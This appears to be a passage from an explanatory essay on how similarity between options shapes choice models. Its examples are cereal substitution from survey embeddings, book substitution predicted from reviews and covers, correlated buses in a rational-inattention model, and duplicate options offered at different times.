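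Economists have used the same kind of question to predict which products shoppers will switch to. In *Triplet Embeddings for Demand Estimation*, Magnolfi, McClure and Sorensen (2022) showed students and online workers one breakfast cereal with eight others and asked which two were most like it. A program turned the resulting 107,820 comparisons among 86 cereals into a map with similar cereals close together. The map puts the chocolate cereals Cocoa Pebbles and Cocoa Krispies together, even though Cocoa Pebbles are closer in sugar, fibre and fat to the fruit-flavoured Tootie Fruities.

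They then estimated how much one cereal's sales rise when another's price goes up by 10%. The estimate was 1.1% for Cocoa Pebbles and Cocoa Krispies and 0.45% for Cocoa Pebbles and Honey Nut Cheerios when they used distances from the survey. It was about 0.7% for both pairs when they used nutritional content. The survey gives more plausible substitutes but barely improves the fit to sales. The model explained 83.4% of the variation without any measure of similarity, 83.7% with nutritional content and 83.8% with the survey. Most changes in a cereal's sales come from its own price, so a model can fit sales well and still be wrong about substitutes.

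Corrêa and colleagues found in food surveys that people's answers about similarity also depend on which other options are offered. They point out that two popular methods for turning such answers into distances assume constant odds, and the cereal study used one of these methods. An analyst may therefore rely on the independence of irrelevant alternatives to build a measure meant to correct for failures of that same assumption.

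### Measuring similarity from text and pictures

Surveys are expensive, so researchers also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to describe a text or picture. Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, tested whether embeddings predict substitution. They asked 9,265 people to choose one of ten books, removed the chosen book and asked them to choose again. The second choice shows directly which book each person substitutes for the first. The researchers fitted mixed logit models to the first choices alone and compared these models' predictions of the second choices with the Luce model's.

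| Information about the books | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Customer reviews | 23% |
| Plot descriptions | 17% |
| Listed attributes | 12% |
| Cover images | 7% |
| Titles | 4% |

Reviews predicted substitution best, and adding attributes or covers did not help. When *Dopamine Detox* became unavailable, 35% of those who had chosen it switched to one self-help book. The Luce model predicted 14% and the model with reviews predicted 27%. But the model with reviews still had more than three quarters of the Luce model's average error, and the choices were hypothetical.

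The analyst has to estimate how much similarity affects people's choices, as well as which options are similar. Among people who first chose a certain fantasy novel, 28% switched to another book in the same series. The review embeddings placed the two books close together, but the model predicted that only 10% would make that switch and that a mystery novel would be the most popular replacement. Compiani and colleagues think the first choices varied too little to show how much this similarity mattered to readers.

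Similarity measured by embeddings may also differ from similarity as people judge it. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or pictures was more similar and found that 12 widely used embedding models only partly matched their answers. Methods that give less weight to reward-model data about answers with close neighbours usually need embeddings to find those neighbours. If an embedding places a correct answer close to a subtly wrong one, such a method would treat them as near-copies, even though a reader who noticed the error would not.

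### When copies should count

A second bus is not always redundant. Matějka and McKay consider a traveller who can take a train with a known payoff of 1/2 or one of two buses. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, with a payoff of 1, or slow, with a payoff of 0. Their model gives the following shares for the train.

| Correlation between the buses' speeds | Train's share if information is free | Train's share if a unit of information costs 0.4 |
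|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 35% |
| 0 | 25% | 15% |
| −0.5 | 12.5% | 0% |

If the two buses are always equally fast, adding the second doesn't change how often the traveller takes the train. If their speeds are independent, the second bus gives the traveller another chance of a fast journey, so train use should fall. When learning the speeds takes effort, it falls even further, because the traveller puts more effort into comparing the buses with each other and less into comparing them with the train. When the correlation between the bus speeds is −0.5, the traveller never takes the train, although both buses are slow one day in eight.

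Options are duplicates to the extent that they turn out well or badly together, whether or not they look alike. Two red buses from different depots may be more distinct than a red and a blue bus that get stuck in the same traffic. For the same reason, a community's size should matter more to home buyers when its homes vary than when they are identical. If a chatbot rewords one answer ten times, the reader still has only one chance of a correct answer, because if the answer is wrong, so are all the rewordings. If the chatbot reached the same conclusion by ten independent methods, the number of answers would be evidence that the conclusion is right.

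Copies can also matter when they are available at different times. For example, a diner who likes soup and salad equally might be able to order soup now or wait and choose between the two later. Under the attribute rule that Gul and colleagues adapted to such decisions, the diner orders soup now with probability 1/4 and, after waiting, chooses soup with probability 1/2. The overall probability of soup is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, compared with 1/2 if the diner could order only later.

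In this model, the extra chance to order soup makes soup more likely because a diner who waits chooses again later, even if they waited because they wanted salad. If the diner's mood is fixed for the whole evening, the earlier soup is only a duplicate, and the probability of soup should stay at 1/2. Similarly, a second bus that leaves an hour after the first will attract extra passengers if people change their minds during the hour, but not if everyone decided at breakfast whether to drive.
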